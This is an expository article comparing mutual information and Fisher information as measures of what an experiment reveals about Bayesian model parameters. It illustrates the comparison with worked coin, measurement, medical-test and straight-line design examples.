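# Mutual Information and Fisher Information as Measures of What Data Teach about Bayesian Model Parameters

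## What do mutual information and Fisher information measure?

Mutual information and Fisher information both measure how much an observation is likely to reveal about the unknown parameters of a statistical model. Statisticians use them to decide what to measure before they run an experiment. Mutual information, which comes from Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters. Fisher information, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1922, describes how sharply the probability of the data changes as the parameters move away from a given value. The two are related, but they have different units, require different inputs, and can lead to different choices of experiment.

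### Priors, posteriors and a coin

Take a coin that lands heads with some unknown probability $\theta$. Here $\theta$ is the only parameter. Someone who has never seen the coin might treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, and that flat distribution is the prior, $p(\theta)$. Now the coin comes up heads. A coin with parameter $\theta$ does this with probability $\theta$, and this probability of the data, read as a function of the parameter, is the likelihood. Bayes' rule multiplies prior by likelihood and rescales the product so that it totals one:

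$$p(\theta\mid y)=\frac{p(y\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(y)}.$$

The result, the posterior, is the density $2\theta$ after heads, which favours high values of $\theta$, and $2(1-\theta)$ after tails. The denominator $p(y)$ is the probability of the outcome averaged over the prior, which is the prediction one would make before the toss. For the flat prior it is one half.

A design is the choice of what to measure, where, when and how often. For a coin, the choices might be whether to toss it once or ten times, and whether to look at it directly or rely on a friend who misreports one toss in four. Real experiments offer more choices. *Optimal experimental design* (Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk, 2024), a survey of the field, mentions where to place a sensor, when to read it, and whether a noisier measurement would do. The survey stresses that any useful notion of an "informative" design has to work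 before the data exist.

Two more quantities complete the toolkit. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is:

$$H=-\int p(\theta)\log p(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

with a sum in place of the integral when the outcomes are discrete. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. An even chance of heads or tails has entropy $\log 2\approx0.693$ nats, and a certain outcome has entropy zero. For continuous quantities the scale has no natural zero. The flat prior on the coin happens to have entropy 0, anything more concentrated on the same interval has negative entropy, and a change of units shifts all of these numbers together. Only differences mean anything.

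The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares two distributions by averaging the logarithm of their ratio:

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(\theta)\log\frac{p(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

It is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

### Mutual information

Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied Shannon's entropy to a prior over parameters and proposed judging an experiment by the information it should add, on average, between prior and posterior. This quantity is now usually called mutual information or expected information gain. Lindley had in mind investigations whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". According to Huan and colleagues, José Bernardo gave the criterion a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. He showed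 that if an investigator must report a probability distribution for the parameters, and the report is rated by a logarithmic score, then the expected improvement in score equals Lindley's quantity.

It has several equivalent forms, and they all come from one rearrangement of Bayes' rule:

$$\log\frac{p(\theta\mid y)}{p(\theta)}=\log\frac{p(y\mid\theta)}{p(y)}.$$

Average either side over every pair of parameter and outcome that the prior and the likelihood can generate, and the result is the mutual information $I(\theta;y)$. Different groupings of the terms give

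$$I(\theta;y)=H(\theta)-\mathbb{E}_y\,H(\theta\mid y)$$
$$=\mathbb{E}_y\,D\big(p(\theta\mid y)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big)$$
$$=H(y)-\mathbb{E}_\theta\,H(y\mid\theta).$$

In words, these are the expected drop in the entropy of the parameters, the expected divergence of the posterior from the prior, and the entropy of the prediction minus the average entropy it would have if we knew the parameters.

One toss of a completely unknown coin gives, on average, 0.193 nats of information about $\theta$, or a little over a quarter of a bit, and all three calculations agree on this value. The prior has entropy 0 and either posterior has entropy $\tfrac12-\log2\approx-0.193$, so the expected drop in entropy is 0.193. The divergence of either posterior from the prior is also 0.193. The prediction has entropy 0.693 before the toss. If $\theta$ were known, that entropy would still average 0.5, because the toss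 would still be random, and the difference is again 0.193.

The entropy drop and the divergence can differ for a single data set, but *On the Sample Information About Parameter and Prediction* (2011) notes that they are equal when averaged over data sets. Suppose a coin is fair with probability 0.95 and two-headed with probability 0.05. If it lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises to about 0.095, and the entropy rises from 0.199 to 0.314 nats. The divergence is still positive, at 0.017 nats, because beliefs changed. If it lands tails, the coin must be fair, and the entropy falls to zero. Weighted by the probabilities of heads and tails, both measures average 0.033 nats. Mutual information is this average, so it can never be negative, even though a single result can leave an investigator more uncertain. *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) describes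 it as a property of the full experiment under the prior, not of any one posterior. It is zero exactly when parameters and data are independent.

The form of mutual information written in terms of predictions is often the most helpful for choosing experiments. *Robust Bayesian Decision Making under Adversarial Uncertainty* (2026) credits its use in design to Houlsby and colleagues (2011). By this criterion, a good measurement has a result that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if we knew the parameters. Pure static is also hard to predict, but knowing the parameters would not help, so the two entropies cancel and the mutual information is zero.

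Mutual information does not require a linear model or normal distributions. It also stays the same if $\theta$ is replaced by its logarithm or any other one-to-one function of $\theta$. But it depends strongly on the prior, so the same toss gives less information to someone who already knows the coin's bias well.

### Fisher information

Fisher information starts from the likelihood alone. The score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to the parameter,

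$$s(\theta;y)=\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log p(y\mid\theta).$$

Ly, Marsman and colleagues (2017), in *A Tutorial on Fisher Information*, describe it as the sensitivity of the model to changes in $\theta$ at a particular value of $\theta$. For one toss of the coin the score is $1/\theta$ after heads and $-1/(1-\theta)$ after tails. If $\theta$ is the true value, these average to zero, and the same holds for any sufficiently smooth model. Fisher information is the variance of the score:

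$$F(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\mid\theta}\big[s(\theta;y)^2\big].$$

For the coin, the Fisher information is $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, which is 4 for a fair coin and about 11.1 for a coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Calculating it requires a value of $\theta$ but no prior.

There is a second route to the same number. Differentiate the statement that the score averages to zero, and out comes

$$F(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{y\mid\theta}\left[\frac{\partial^2}{\partial\theta^2}\log p(y\mid\theta)\right],$$

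the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. (The step requires that the log-likelihood be twice differentiable and that the range of possible outcomes not depend on $\theta$.) Strong curvature means that the log-likelihood falls away steeply on both sides of its peak, so that nearby parameter values explain the data noticeably worse. A nearly flat log-likelihood leaves many values in contention.

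The link to the Kullback–Leibler divergence takes only a few lines. Compare the distribution of the data at $\theta$ with the distribution at a neighbouring value $\theta+\delta$, and expand the logarithm in powers of $\delta$. The constant terms cancel. The term in $\delta$ contains the average score, which is zero. What remains is

$$D\big(p(y\mid\theta)\,\|\,p(y\mid\theta+\delta)\big)\approx\tfrac12F(\theta)\,\delta^2.$$

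Fisher information is therefore the second derivative of the divergence at $\delta=0$, or the matrix of second derivatives when there are several parameters, as *A guide to choosing data compression methods for cosmological inference* (2026) sets out. The approximation is very accurate when $\delta$ is small. For coins with $\theta=0.5$ and $\theta=0.6$, the exact divergence is 0.0204 nats and the formula gives 0.02, but for 0.5 and 0.9 the exact value is 0.51 and the formula gives 0.32.

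Much of the practical appeal of Fisher information comes from the Cramér–Rao bound. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at the parameter, and it is unbiased if its guesses average out to the true value, whatever that value is. Every unbiased estimator $\hat\theta$ satisfies

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)\ge\frac{1}{F(\theta)}.$$

Fisher information adds across independent observations, so $n$ tosses carry $n$ times the information of one. The share of heads in $n$ tosses has variance $\theta(1-\theta)/n$, which equals the bound. More generally, the variance of the maximum likelihood estimate (the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable) approaches the bound as the sample grows. Ly and colleagues use this to plan an experiment. For a standard error of at most 0.1, they plan for the least informative case, a fair coin, which requires 25 tosses.

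The bound applies only to unbiased estimators. *Mutual Information Bounded by Fisher Information* (2024) notes that it is meaningful mainly when the number of repetitions is large, and that prior knowledge can bring the average error below it. For example, after a single toss, the posterior mean under the flat prior is 2/3 for heads and 1/3 for tails. If the coin is fair, the squared error is 1/36 either way, well below the bound of 1/4. For coins that nearly always land the same way, the posterior mean has a larger error than an unbiased estimate would.

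Fisher information also depends on how one writes the parameter. A fair coin is the least informative case for $\theta$ but the most informative for the log-odds, $\log(\theta/(1-\theta))$, about which a toss has Fisher information $\theta(1-\theta)$. When $\theta$ is near 0 or 1, a given step in log-odds barely changes the probability of heads, so a toss provides little information about it.

Fisher information is easily confused with observed information. Fisher information averages the curvature over all the data that might arise, while observed information is the curvature for the data that did arise. At $\theta=0.9$, a single head has an observed information of about 1.2 and a single tail has 100; weighting them by nine to one gives the 11.1 above. Statisticians have long disagreed about which of the two should describe the precision of an estimate once the data are in. *Relative Performance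 of Expected and Observed Fisher Information in Covariance Estimation* (2013) traces much of the dispute to a 1978 paper by Efron and Hinkley, which gave a number of examples where observed information does better. *Efficiency of Observed Information Adaptive Designs* (2019) also favors observed information, provided the error that matters is the error conditional on the kind of sample obtained. An investigator deciding what to measure next must use Fisher information for the next observation, because its observed information does not exist until the observation is made.

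### From a matrix to a number

With several parameters, the score has one component for each, and Fisher information becomes a matrix with the variances of the components on the diagonal and their covariances off it. Two such matrices can't always be ranked by size. One design may provide much information about the first parameter and little about the second, while another does the reverse, so that neither matrix is larger. To choose between such designs, an investigator has to reduce each matrix to a single number.

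The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues, which for a diagonal matrix is simply the product of the diagonal entries. D-optimality is the rule of choosing the design with the largest determinant of the Fisher information matrix. In linear models with normal noise this minimises the volume of the confidence region for the parameters. A-optimality is the rule of choosing the design with the smallest trace of the *inverse* matrix, which approximates the total variance of the estimates. The names go back to Jack Kiefer in the 1950s. Here are two invented designs for a model with two parameters, both with diagonal matrices:

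| Design | Diagonal entries | Trace | Determinant | Trace of the inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 20 and 1 | 21 | 20 | 1.05 |
| Balanced | 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | 0.50 |

D-optimality picks the lopsided design and A-optimality the balanced one. Maximizing the trace of the matrix itself also picks the lopsided design, so it is a different rule from A-optimality, as Huan and colleagues point out. They also note that a linear change of parameters, such as a change of units, never alters the D-optimal design. Such a change can alter the A-optimal design: if we express the second parameter in units ten times larger, its variance shrinks a hundredfold, the trace of the inverse becomes 0.06 for the lopsided design and 0.25 for the balanced one, and A-optimality switches to the lopsided design.

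A number computed from the Fisher information matrix, such as its trace, may still depend on the unknown parameters. It does not in linear models with normal noise of fixed size. In most other models, the investigator must evaluate the matrix at a best guess, guard against the worst case, or average over a prior. Averaging the trace over the prior, for example, gives the expected value of a measure called Fisher information gain.

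### What any measure of information must satisfy

Ginebra (2007), in *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment*, gives three minimum requirements for every measure of information, however different the measures are otherwise. The measure must be a real number. It must be zero for an experiment whose results have the same distribution whatever the parameters are. And if the data from one experiment, plus some extra randomness, can reproduce the data from another without knowledge of the parameters, the first experiment must score at least as high as the second.

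The last requirement is that adding noise to an observation must never increase its measured information. For example, anyone who sees the coin directly can imitate the unreliable friend by reversing one toss in four at random, but no randomising can turn the friend's reports back into the true results. Mutual information under the flat prior falls from 0.193 nats for the direct observation to 0.043 for the report. Fisher information falls from 4 to 1 for a fair coin, and from 11.1 to 1.2 at $\theta=0.9$. A measure that gave the friend's report a higher value than the direct observation "would make for a silly information measure", in Ginebra's words. A deeper justification goes back to David Blackwell's work in the early 1950s, which showed that an experiment that can reproduce another in this way is at least as good for every decision that depends on the parameters.

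Mutual information meets all three requirements as it stands. Fisher information satisfies the noise requirement in matrix form, since the difference between the two matrices is never negative in any direction, but turning it into a single number requires choosing how to summarise the matrix and where to evaluate it. Ginebra allows evaluating it at a guess, averaging it over a distribution, or taking its largest or smallest value over the parameters. The choice matters because the average can be infinite, as it is for the coin under a flat prior. If the parameter can take only a few separate values, as with the fair and two-headed coins, Fisher information does not exist because there is no derivative to take.

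The requirements are deliberately weak and do not settle most comparisons between experiments. If the lopsided and balanced designs in the table are linear measurements with normal noise of known size, neither can reproduce the other, because each is more informative about one of the parameters. Valid measures may rank such a pair either way. Disagreements between mutual information and Fisher information arise among pairs like this, where neither experiment is a noisier version of the other.

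Both measures can be written in terms of divergences. Mutual information is the average, over the prior, of the divergence between the data distribution at each parameter value and the overall prediction $p(y)$, which is the prior-weighted average of those distributions. Fisher information compares the data distribution at one parameter value with those at immediately neighbouring values. For a toss of the coin, mutual information under the flat prior is 0.193 nats, while Fisher information varies with the probability of heads, from a minimum of 4 at one half to arbitrarily large values near 0 and 1. Only mutual information depends on the prior, which is why *Fair Multi-party Machine Learning* (2019), a study of how to value contributed data, suggests it for those who have some idea how uncertain the parameters were beforehand.

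## Why does mutual information depend on how uncertain the parameters already are?

An observation cannot reduce uncertainty about a parameter that is already known exactly. Mutual information accounts for this through the prior, but Fisher information does not. The difference is easiest to see for a single measurement with normal noise, where both have short formulas.

### One measurement with normal noise

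Let the unknown $\theta$ have a normal prior with variance $v$, and let the measurement $y$ equal $\theta$ plus independent normal noise with variance $s$. A normal distribution with variance $V$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log(2\pi eV)$. Before the measurement, $y$ is uncertain both because of the noise and because we do not know $\theta$, so its variance is $v+s$. If we knew $\theta$, only the noise would remain, with variance $s$. Mutual information is the difference between the two entropies:

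$$I(\theta;y)=\tfrac12\log\big(2\pi e(v+s)\big)-\tfrac12\log(2\pi es)=\tfrac12\log\!\Big(1+\frac vs\Big).$$

For Fisher information, the score is $(y-\theta)/s$. The average square of $y-\theta$ is $s$, so the average square of the score is $s/s^2$, and

$$F=\frac1s.$$

Fisher information does not depend on the prior variance $v$. Combining the two results gives $I=\tfrac12\log(1+vF)$, so in this model mutual information depends on Fisher information only through its product with the prior variance.

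Simeone and Romano (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI*, describe the same subtraction of entropies in terms of disagreement. Mutual information is zero if all the still-plausible parameter values lead to the same prediction, and large if they lead to different predictions. In the normal model, $v$ is the spread of the predictions across plausible values of $\theta$, and $s$ is the spread that would remain if $\theta$ were known. The "prior" here is what the investigator believes just before the measurement, so it already reflects earlier data.

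We can also derive this formula from the posterior. The precision of a normal distribution is one over its variance, and Bayes' rule adds precisions, so the posterior has precision $1/v+1/s$ and the entropy falls by the same amount whatever the value of $y$. Namjoo (2024), in *Bayesian forecasting with information theory*, points out that $e^{-I}$ is the ratio of the posterior standard deviation to the prior one. A mutual information of $\log2$, or one bit, means that the measurement halves the standard deviation, which happens when $v=3s$. Namjoo suggests this as a threshold for an experiment worth doing, but concedes that the boundary is not sharp.

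### Two lengths to measure

Suppose a carpenter can measure only one of two pieces and wants to know which measurement would be more informative. The first is a steel rod. The machine that made it produces lengths with a standard deviation of 0.1 mm, and the ruler has an error of 0.5 mm. The second is a rough-sawn plank. The carpenter has guessed its length by eye to within about 10 mm, and its ragged ends give any measurement an error of 5 mm.

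| | Rod | Plank |
|---|---|---|
| Prior standard deviation (mm) | 0.1 | 10 |
| Noise standard deviation (mm) | 0.5 | 5 |
| Fisher information (per mm²) | 4 | 0.04 |
| Mutual information (nats) | 0.020 | 0.805 |
| Posterior standard deviation (mm) | 0.098 | 4.47 |

Fisher information is 100 times as large for the rod as for the plank, while mutual information is about 41 times as large for the plank as for the rod. Both are measured in millimetres, so a difference in units does not explain the reversal.

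How much the carpenter learns from a measurement depends on the size of the noise relative to the prior uncertainty. For the rod, the ruler's error is five times the prior uncertainty. If the ruler shows the rod to be half a millimetre too long, measurement error is the most likely explanation, and the carpenter should move the estimate only 4% of the way towards the reading. For the plank, the noise is half the prior uncertainty, so the estimate should move 80% of the way. Measuring reduces the variance from 100 to 20 mm² for the plank and from 0.0100 to 0.0096 mm² for the rod. A carpenter who cared only about total squared error, not entropy, would therefore also measure the plank.

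Fisher information correctly describes the precision of each reading taken by itself, and someone who had only the two readings would know the rod's length more precisely. But the carpenter also has prior knowledge of the length.

One way to repair the comparison is to measure each length in units of its own prior standard deviation. Fisher information then becomes $vF$, which is 0.04 for the rod and 4 for the plank, and the ranking turns round. Another is to add the prior precision. For the rod this gives $100+4=104$, and for the plank $0.01+0.04=0.05$. The sum by itself doesn't help the comparison, since it still favours the rod, and by a wider margin than before. It is the posterior precision, and the carpenter will indeed know the rod better after either measurement, because the carpenter knew it better to start with. To find what the measurement contributed, we have to compare the sum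 with the precision before it:

$$I=\tfrac12\log\frac{1/v+F}{1/v}.$$

The ratio is 1.04 for the rod and 5 for the plank. Averaging a hundred measurements of the rod would reduce the noise variance to a hundredth and raise the rod's ratio to 5. The mutual information would then be the same for both pieces, although the Fisher information would be 400 for the rod and 0.04 for the plank.

The reversal can occur only when the two measurements are of different unknowns. If the carpenter were choosing between two instruments for the same plank, $v$ would be the same for both, and the less noisy instrument would score higher on both measures.

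### Averaging over a prior is not the same as using its width

A common way to make Fisher information Bayesian is to average it over the prior. In the normal model, $F$ is $1/s$ at every $\theta$, so its average is also $1/s$, however wide the prior is. The coin is a better test because its Fisher information, $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$, varies with $\theta$.

Take someone who began with the flat prior and has since seen $a-1$ heads and $a-1$ tails. Their current prior for the next toss is called Beta$(a,a)$ and has a density proportional to $\theta^{a-1}(1-\theta)^{a-1}$. The larger $a$ is, the more tightly it concentrates around one half. Because the prior is symmetric, heads and tails are equally likely and the prediction has entropy $\log2$. For whole-number $a$, averaging the entropy of a toss with known $\theta$ gives a short sum, and so

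$$I=\log2-\sum_{k=a+1}^{2a}\frac1k,\qquad \mathbb{E}_\theta F(\theta)=\frac{2(2a-1)}{a-1}.$$

For $a=1$, the flat prior, the sum is $\tfrac12$, so the mutual information is $\log2-\tfrac12\approx0.193$ nats. The average Fisher information is infinite because the denominator in its formula is zero.

| Seen so far | Prior | Prior standard deviation | Average Fisher information | Mutual information of the next toss (nats) |
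|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Beta(1,1) | 0.289 | infinite | 0.193 |
| 1 head, 1 tail | Beta(2,2) | 0.224 | 6 | 0.110 |
| 9 heads, 9 tails | Beta(10,10) | 0.109 | 4.22 | 0.024 |
| 99 heads, 99 tails | Beta(100,100) | 0.035 | 4.02 | 0.0025 |
| Coin known to be fair | a single point | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Mutual information falls towards zero as the investigator learns more about the coin. The average Fisher information also falls, but it settles at 4. It falls because narrower priors give less weight to values of $\theta$ near 0 and 1, where the curvature is extreme. The prior only sets the weight of each value of $\theta$ in this average, so the distance between those values has no effect.

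Suppose we know for certain that a coin lands heads 21.1% of the time. Its Fisher information is 6, the same as the average for the investigator who has seen one head and one tail. But tossing the known coin teaches us nothing about its probability of heads, so the mutual information is zero, while the investigator gains an average of 0.110 nats from the next toss.

The infinity in the top row is also less meaningful than it looks, because it comes entirely from coins that almost always land the same way. The flat prior gives these coins so little probability that they barely affect how much we expect to learn from a toss. If we trim the prior so that it runs from 0.01 to 0.99, the average Fisher information drops from infinity to about 9.4, while mutual information drops only from 0.193 to 0.184.

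As with the rod and the plank, we can account for the prior's width by adding the prior precision to the average Fisher information. Beta(100,100) has variance 1/804, so its precision is 804. Putting 804 and the average Fisher information of 4.02 into the normal formula gives $\tfrac12\log(808.02/804)$, or 0.0025 nats, which matches the exact answer to the digits shown. For Beta(2,2) the same method gives 0.131 nats, while the true value is 0.110, and for the flat prior it gives infinity. The method works well when the prior is narrow and roughly normal, but fails when the average Fisher information is unreliable.

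*Mutual Information Bounded by Fisher Information* discusses a more careful version, an inequality due to Efroimovich:

$$I(\theta;y)\le\tfrac12\log\frac{\mathbb{E}_\theta F(\theta)+P}{2\pi e}+H(\theta),\qquad P=\int\frac{p'(\theta)^2}{p(\theta)}\,d\theta.$$

The extra term $P$ is the information in the prior. For a normal prior it equals $1/v$, and if the noise is also normal, the two sides of the inequality are equal and give $\tfrac12\log(1+v/s)$ again. But $P$ depends more on how sharply the prior falls at its edges than on how wide it is. A flat prior on an interval drops to zero abruptly at each end, which makes $P$ infinite and the bound useless.

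The paper derives a replacement for a parameter confined to an interval from $a$ to $b$:

$$I(\theta;y)\le\log\!\Big(1+\tfrac12\int_a^b\sqrt{F(\theta)}\,d\theta\Big).$$

For a measurement with normal noise, the integral is the length of the interval divided by the noise standard deviation, so the width of the range of possible values matters again. For the coin, the integral is $\pi$, which gives an upper limit of 0.94 nats. This limit is finite but not much help, because one toss can never give more than $\log 2\approx0.693$ nats.

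### Parameters that are known, and parameters with only a few values

If the investigator already knows $\theta$, then $v=0$ and mutual information is zero, however good the instrument. Fisher information is still $1/s$, because it measures how well the data would separate $\theta$ from nearby values, which doesn't depend on what the investigator already knows. As $v$ grows without limit, so does the mutual information, $\tfrac12\log(1+v/s)$, but slowly. Once $v$ is much larger than $s$, multiplying the prior standard deviation by ten adds only about 2.3 nats.

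If a parameter has finitely many possible values, its entropy can't fall below zero, so no experiment can be expected to remove more than the prior entropy. For the coin that is two-headed with probability 0.05 and otherwise fair, the prior entropy is 0.199 nats, and one toss is expected to remove 0.033 nats. Namjoo proposes reading the ratio of the expected reduction to the prior entropy as the fraction of the available information that the experiment should provide, which is 17% for this toss. In his example, two equally probable rival theories predict measurements five noise standard deviations apart, and a single reading should provide 97.5% of the available information.

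Fisher information has no such ceiling, and it does not exist in such problems. If we treat Namjoo's two predictions as points on a continuous scale, the Fisher information is $1/s$, but this is the curvature at a point and does not depend on where the rival theory is. It would still be $1/s$ if the predictions were only a twentieth of a noise standard deviation apart, even though a reading would then deliver only about 0.05% of the available information.

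### Two medical tests

In all the examples so far, less prior uncertainty has meant less to learn. Berger, Bernardo and Sun (2009), in *The Formal Definition of Reference Priors*, state this as a general tendency: "the sharper the prior the smaller the amount of information to be expected". This is a good rule of thumb, but it isn't always true. The prior can also change which experiment is best for learning about the same unknown.

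Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, give a neat example with two blood tests for the same condition. Test A practically never misses the condition, but half of the healthy patients also test positive. Test B is wrong about 18.4% of the time in either direction. If the doctor thinks the patient has an even chance of having the condition, the tests are equally informative, at about 0.22 nats. Away from even odds they separate. The values below follow from the stated error rates:

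| Prior probability of the condition | Test A (nats) | Test B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| 30% | 0.162 | 0.183 |
| 50% | 0.216 | 0.216 |
| 70% | 0.215 | 0.183 |
| 95% | 0.082 | 0.044 |

Test A is equivalent to the two-headed coin, with the condition in place of the second head and a positive result in place of heads, so the entry at 5% is the same 0.033 nats. At that prior probability, more than half of all patients test positive, nearly all of them healthy, and a positive result raises the probability of the condition only to 9.5%. A positive result on test B raises it to about 19%. Test A's great strength is that a negative result almost rules out the condition. This matters more when the condition is common, because a doctor who was fairly sure that the patient had it learns a lot from a negative result.

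Test B treats the two possibilities alike, so the information it gives depends only on how far the prior is from even odds. Test A treats them differently, and is most informative when the probability of the condition is 60%, where it gives 0.223 nats, even though a doctor at 60% is slightly less uncertain than one at 50%. The information a test gives can therefore depend on which possibility the prior favors, as well as on how uncertain the prior is. Go and Isaac are concerned with doctors whose priors may be slightly wrong, and argue that near even odds a cautious doctor could reasonably prefer test B, because the information it gives changes less with the prior.

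Because the order flips, neither test can be a noisier version of the other.

### Should a measure of data depend on who is looking?

Many people find this dependence uncomfortable. Everyone who watches a coin toss sees the same event, so it seems odd that the toss should carry 0.193 nats of information for one spectator and 0.0025 for another. A measure that changes with each laboratory's opinions also looks like a poor basis for two laboratories to agree on how informative a data set is. The worry is old. Lindley had expressed the opinion that a theory of the information in an experiment seems to need Bayesian ideas, and Finch, at the Australian National University, set out to see how far such a theory could go without assigning probabilities to hypotheses.

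The two spectators can learn different amounts from the toss, although the objection is right that something about it, the likelihood, is the same for both. After one head, the newcomer's estimate of the coin's bias goes from 0.5 to 0.667, while the estimate of someone who has already watched 99 heads and 99 tails goes from 0.5 to 0.5025. Any single figure for how much can be learned from the toss would be wrong for at least one of them. The statistician Debabrata Basu, quoted in *Information, Bayesian* (Stern, 2005), expressed the subjective view this way: "Information is what it does for you: It changes your opinion."

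Namjoo replies to the objection differently, noting that all Bayesian inference depends on a prior, not just mutual information. He holds that non-Bayesian methods have a similar dependence that is harder to see. Fisher information gives this some support, because outside special cases such as the normal measurement, someone has to supply a value of $\theta$, and they draw on some opinion about the parameter to pick it. They only avoid having to state how confident they are in that opinion.

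Mutual information can be used to compare experiments without relying on one observer's prior. Some comparisons hold under every prior, as when one experiment is a noisier version of the other, and Lindley compared some pairs of experiments without reference to priors. For the remaining pairs, one option that Ginebra lists is to use the largest mutual information that any prior could give, which information theorists call the capacity. But the prior that achieves it may be one that hardly anybody holds. For a single coin toss the capacity is $\log2$, and the prior that achieves it gives equal probability to a two-headed and a two-tailed coin. *Maximizing the information learned from finite data selects a simple model* (2017) looks at coins tossed several times and at normal measurements of a parameter between 0 and 1, and finds that the maximising prior puts all its weight on a few separate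 values, with more of them as the data improve. For a normal measurement of a parameter with no bounds, there is no maximum, because a wider prior always gives more mutual information.

Berger and colleagues use a related idea to construct a prior for people who want their conclusions to depend only on the model and the data. They choose the prior that maximizes the mutual information between the parameters and the data in the limit of endless repetitions of the experiment. In well-behaved models with one parameter, this prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, so here Fisher information determines the prior used to calculate mutual information. For the coin, the prior is Beta(½,½), and one toss then provides an average of 0.307 nats. This is a reasonable convention when no one's opinion should take precedence, but an investigator who knows more than this prior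 assumes will learn a different amount on average.

A convention of this kind can lead a doctor to choose the less informative blood test. Test A has a capacity of 0.223 nats and test B has a capacity of 0.216, so test A would rank first for every doctor. But a doctor screening for a condition that affects one patient in twenty would learn about 30% more per patient from test B.

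## When do the two measures rank observations alike?

For measurements of a single unknown with normal noise, the two measures always rank observations the same way, because mutual information, $\tfrac12\log(1+vF)$, where $v$ is the prior variance, rises with the Fisher information $F$. With two or more unknowns, the ranking can depend on the width of the prior, even when every measurement depends on the same unknowns. The measures agree most reliably when the prior is wide or the data are plentiful, provided the investigator summarises the Fisher information matrix by its determinant.

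### The linear model with several parameters

Suppose the data are a linear function of $d$ parameters plus normal noise, $y=G\theta+\text{noise}$, where the matrix $G$ has one row per measurement and the noise has covariance matrix $\Gamma$. The score is $G^\top\Gamma^{-1}(y-G\theta)$, and its covariance is

$$F=G^\top\Gamma^{-1}G,$$

the same at every $\theta$. Let the prior be normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A normal distribution with covariance $C$ has entropy $\tfrac12\log\det(2\pi eC)$. Bayes' rule adds precisions here too, so the posterior covariance is $(\Sigma^{-1}+F)^{-1}$ whatever the data turn out to be. Subtracting the posterior entropy from the prior entropy gives

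$$I(\theta;y)=\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac12\log\det(\Sigma^{-1}+F)=\tfrac12\log\det(\mathrm{Id}+\Sigma F),$$

where $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix. The prior term is the same for every design, so the design with the greatest mutual information is the one whose posterior covariance has the smallest determinant. Huan and colleagues call this rule Bayesian D-optimality. They point out that, unlike the classical rule, it still works when there are fewer measurements than parameters and $F$ has no inverse.

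The formula is easier to read through the eigenvalues $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_d$ of $\Sigma F$:

$$I(\theta;y)=\tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^d\log(1+\lambda_i).$$

Each $\lambda_i$ corresponds to $v/s$ in the one-parameter case and is the ratio of prior variance to noise variance along one direction in parameter space. A large $\lambda_i$ contributes about $\tfrac12\log\lambda_i$ and a small one about $\tfrac12\lambda_i$, which leads to two limits.

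If the prior is very wide in every direction, then

$$I(\theta;y)\approx\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac12\log\det F.$$

Only the second term depends on the design, so mutual information ranks designs by the determinant of Fisher information. This is ordinary D-optimality.

If the prior is very narrow, then

$$I(\theta;y)\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma F).$$

Fisher information $F$ now enters through a trace weighted by the prior covariance $\Sigma$. The weighting makes the trace independent of the parameters' units, because a change of units alters $\Sigma$ and $F$ in opposite ways. Some designers instead maximise the unweighted trace, which changes with the units.

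The logarithm accounts for the difference between the limits. Under a wide prior, the first good measurement in a neglected direction removes a lot of uncertainty, and the tenth measurement in a familiar direction removes little, so it is better to spread the effort. Under a narrow prior, no measurement removes much uncertainty, and the total reduction is nearly proportional to effort. The best plan is then to put all the effort into whichever measurement reduces uncertainty most.

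### Four measurements of a straight line

Take a line with unknown intercept $a$ and slope $b$. An investigator can measure its height at four points between $x=0$ and $x=1$, each time with noise variance 1. The priors on $a$ and $b$ are independent and normal with the same variance $v$. One design places two measurements at each end, and another places all four at $x=1$. Their Fisher information matrices are

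$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{and}\quad\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

For the first design, $F$ has determinant 4 and trace 6, and for the second it has determinant 0 and trace 8. When two parameters have equal prior variances $v$, the determinant of $\mathrm{Id}+\Sigma F$ is $1+v\operatorname{tr}F+v^2\det F$, so mutual information is $\tfrac12\log(1+6v+4v^2)$ for the first design and $\tfrac12\log(1+8v)$ for the second. The table also includes a compromise with one measurement at 0 and three at 1, which gives determinant 3 and trace 7.

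| Prior variance | Two at each end (nats) | One at 0, three at 1 (nats) | All four at 1 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.31 | 5.17 | 3.34 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.805 | 0.829 | 0.805 |
| 0.01 | 0.029 | 0.034 | 0.038 |

At a prior variance of 100, the split design has much higher mutual information, as its determinant suggests. At 0.01, the ranking is reversed and matches the ranking by trace.

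A measurement at $x=1$ gives information about the sum $a+b$, whose prior variance is $2v$, while one at $x=0$ gives information about $a$ alone, whose prior variance is $v$. When $v=100$, a single reading at $x=1$ cuts the variance of the sum from 200 to about 1. Three more readings at $x=1$ add little, and the variance of the difference $a-b$ stays at 200. When $v=0.01$, all four readings at $x=1$ together reduce the variance of the sum only from 0.02 to about 0.0185. The sum is still more uncertain than $a$ after every reading, so there is never a reason to move to $x=0$.

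Between the limits, neither the determinant nor the trace identifies the best design. The compromise has the highest mutual information for prior variances between one third and 1, with ties at both boundaries. (No design with interior points can do better than all of these, because moving any one measurement to one end or the other never lowers the mutual information.)

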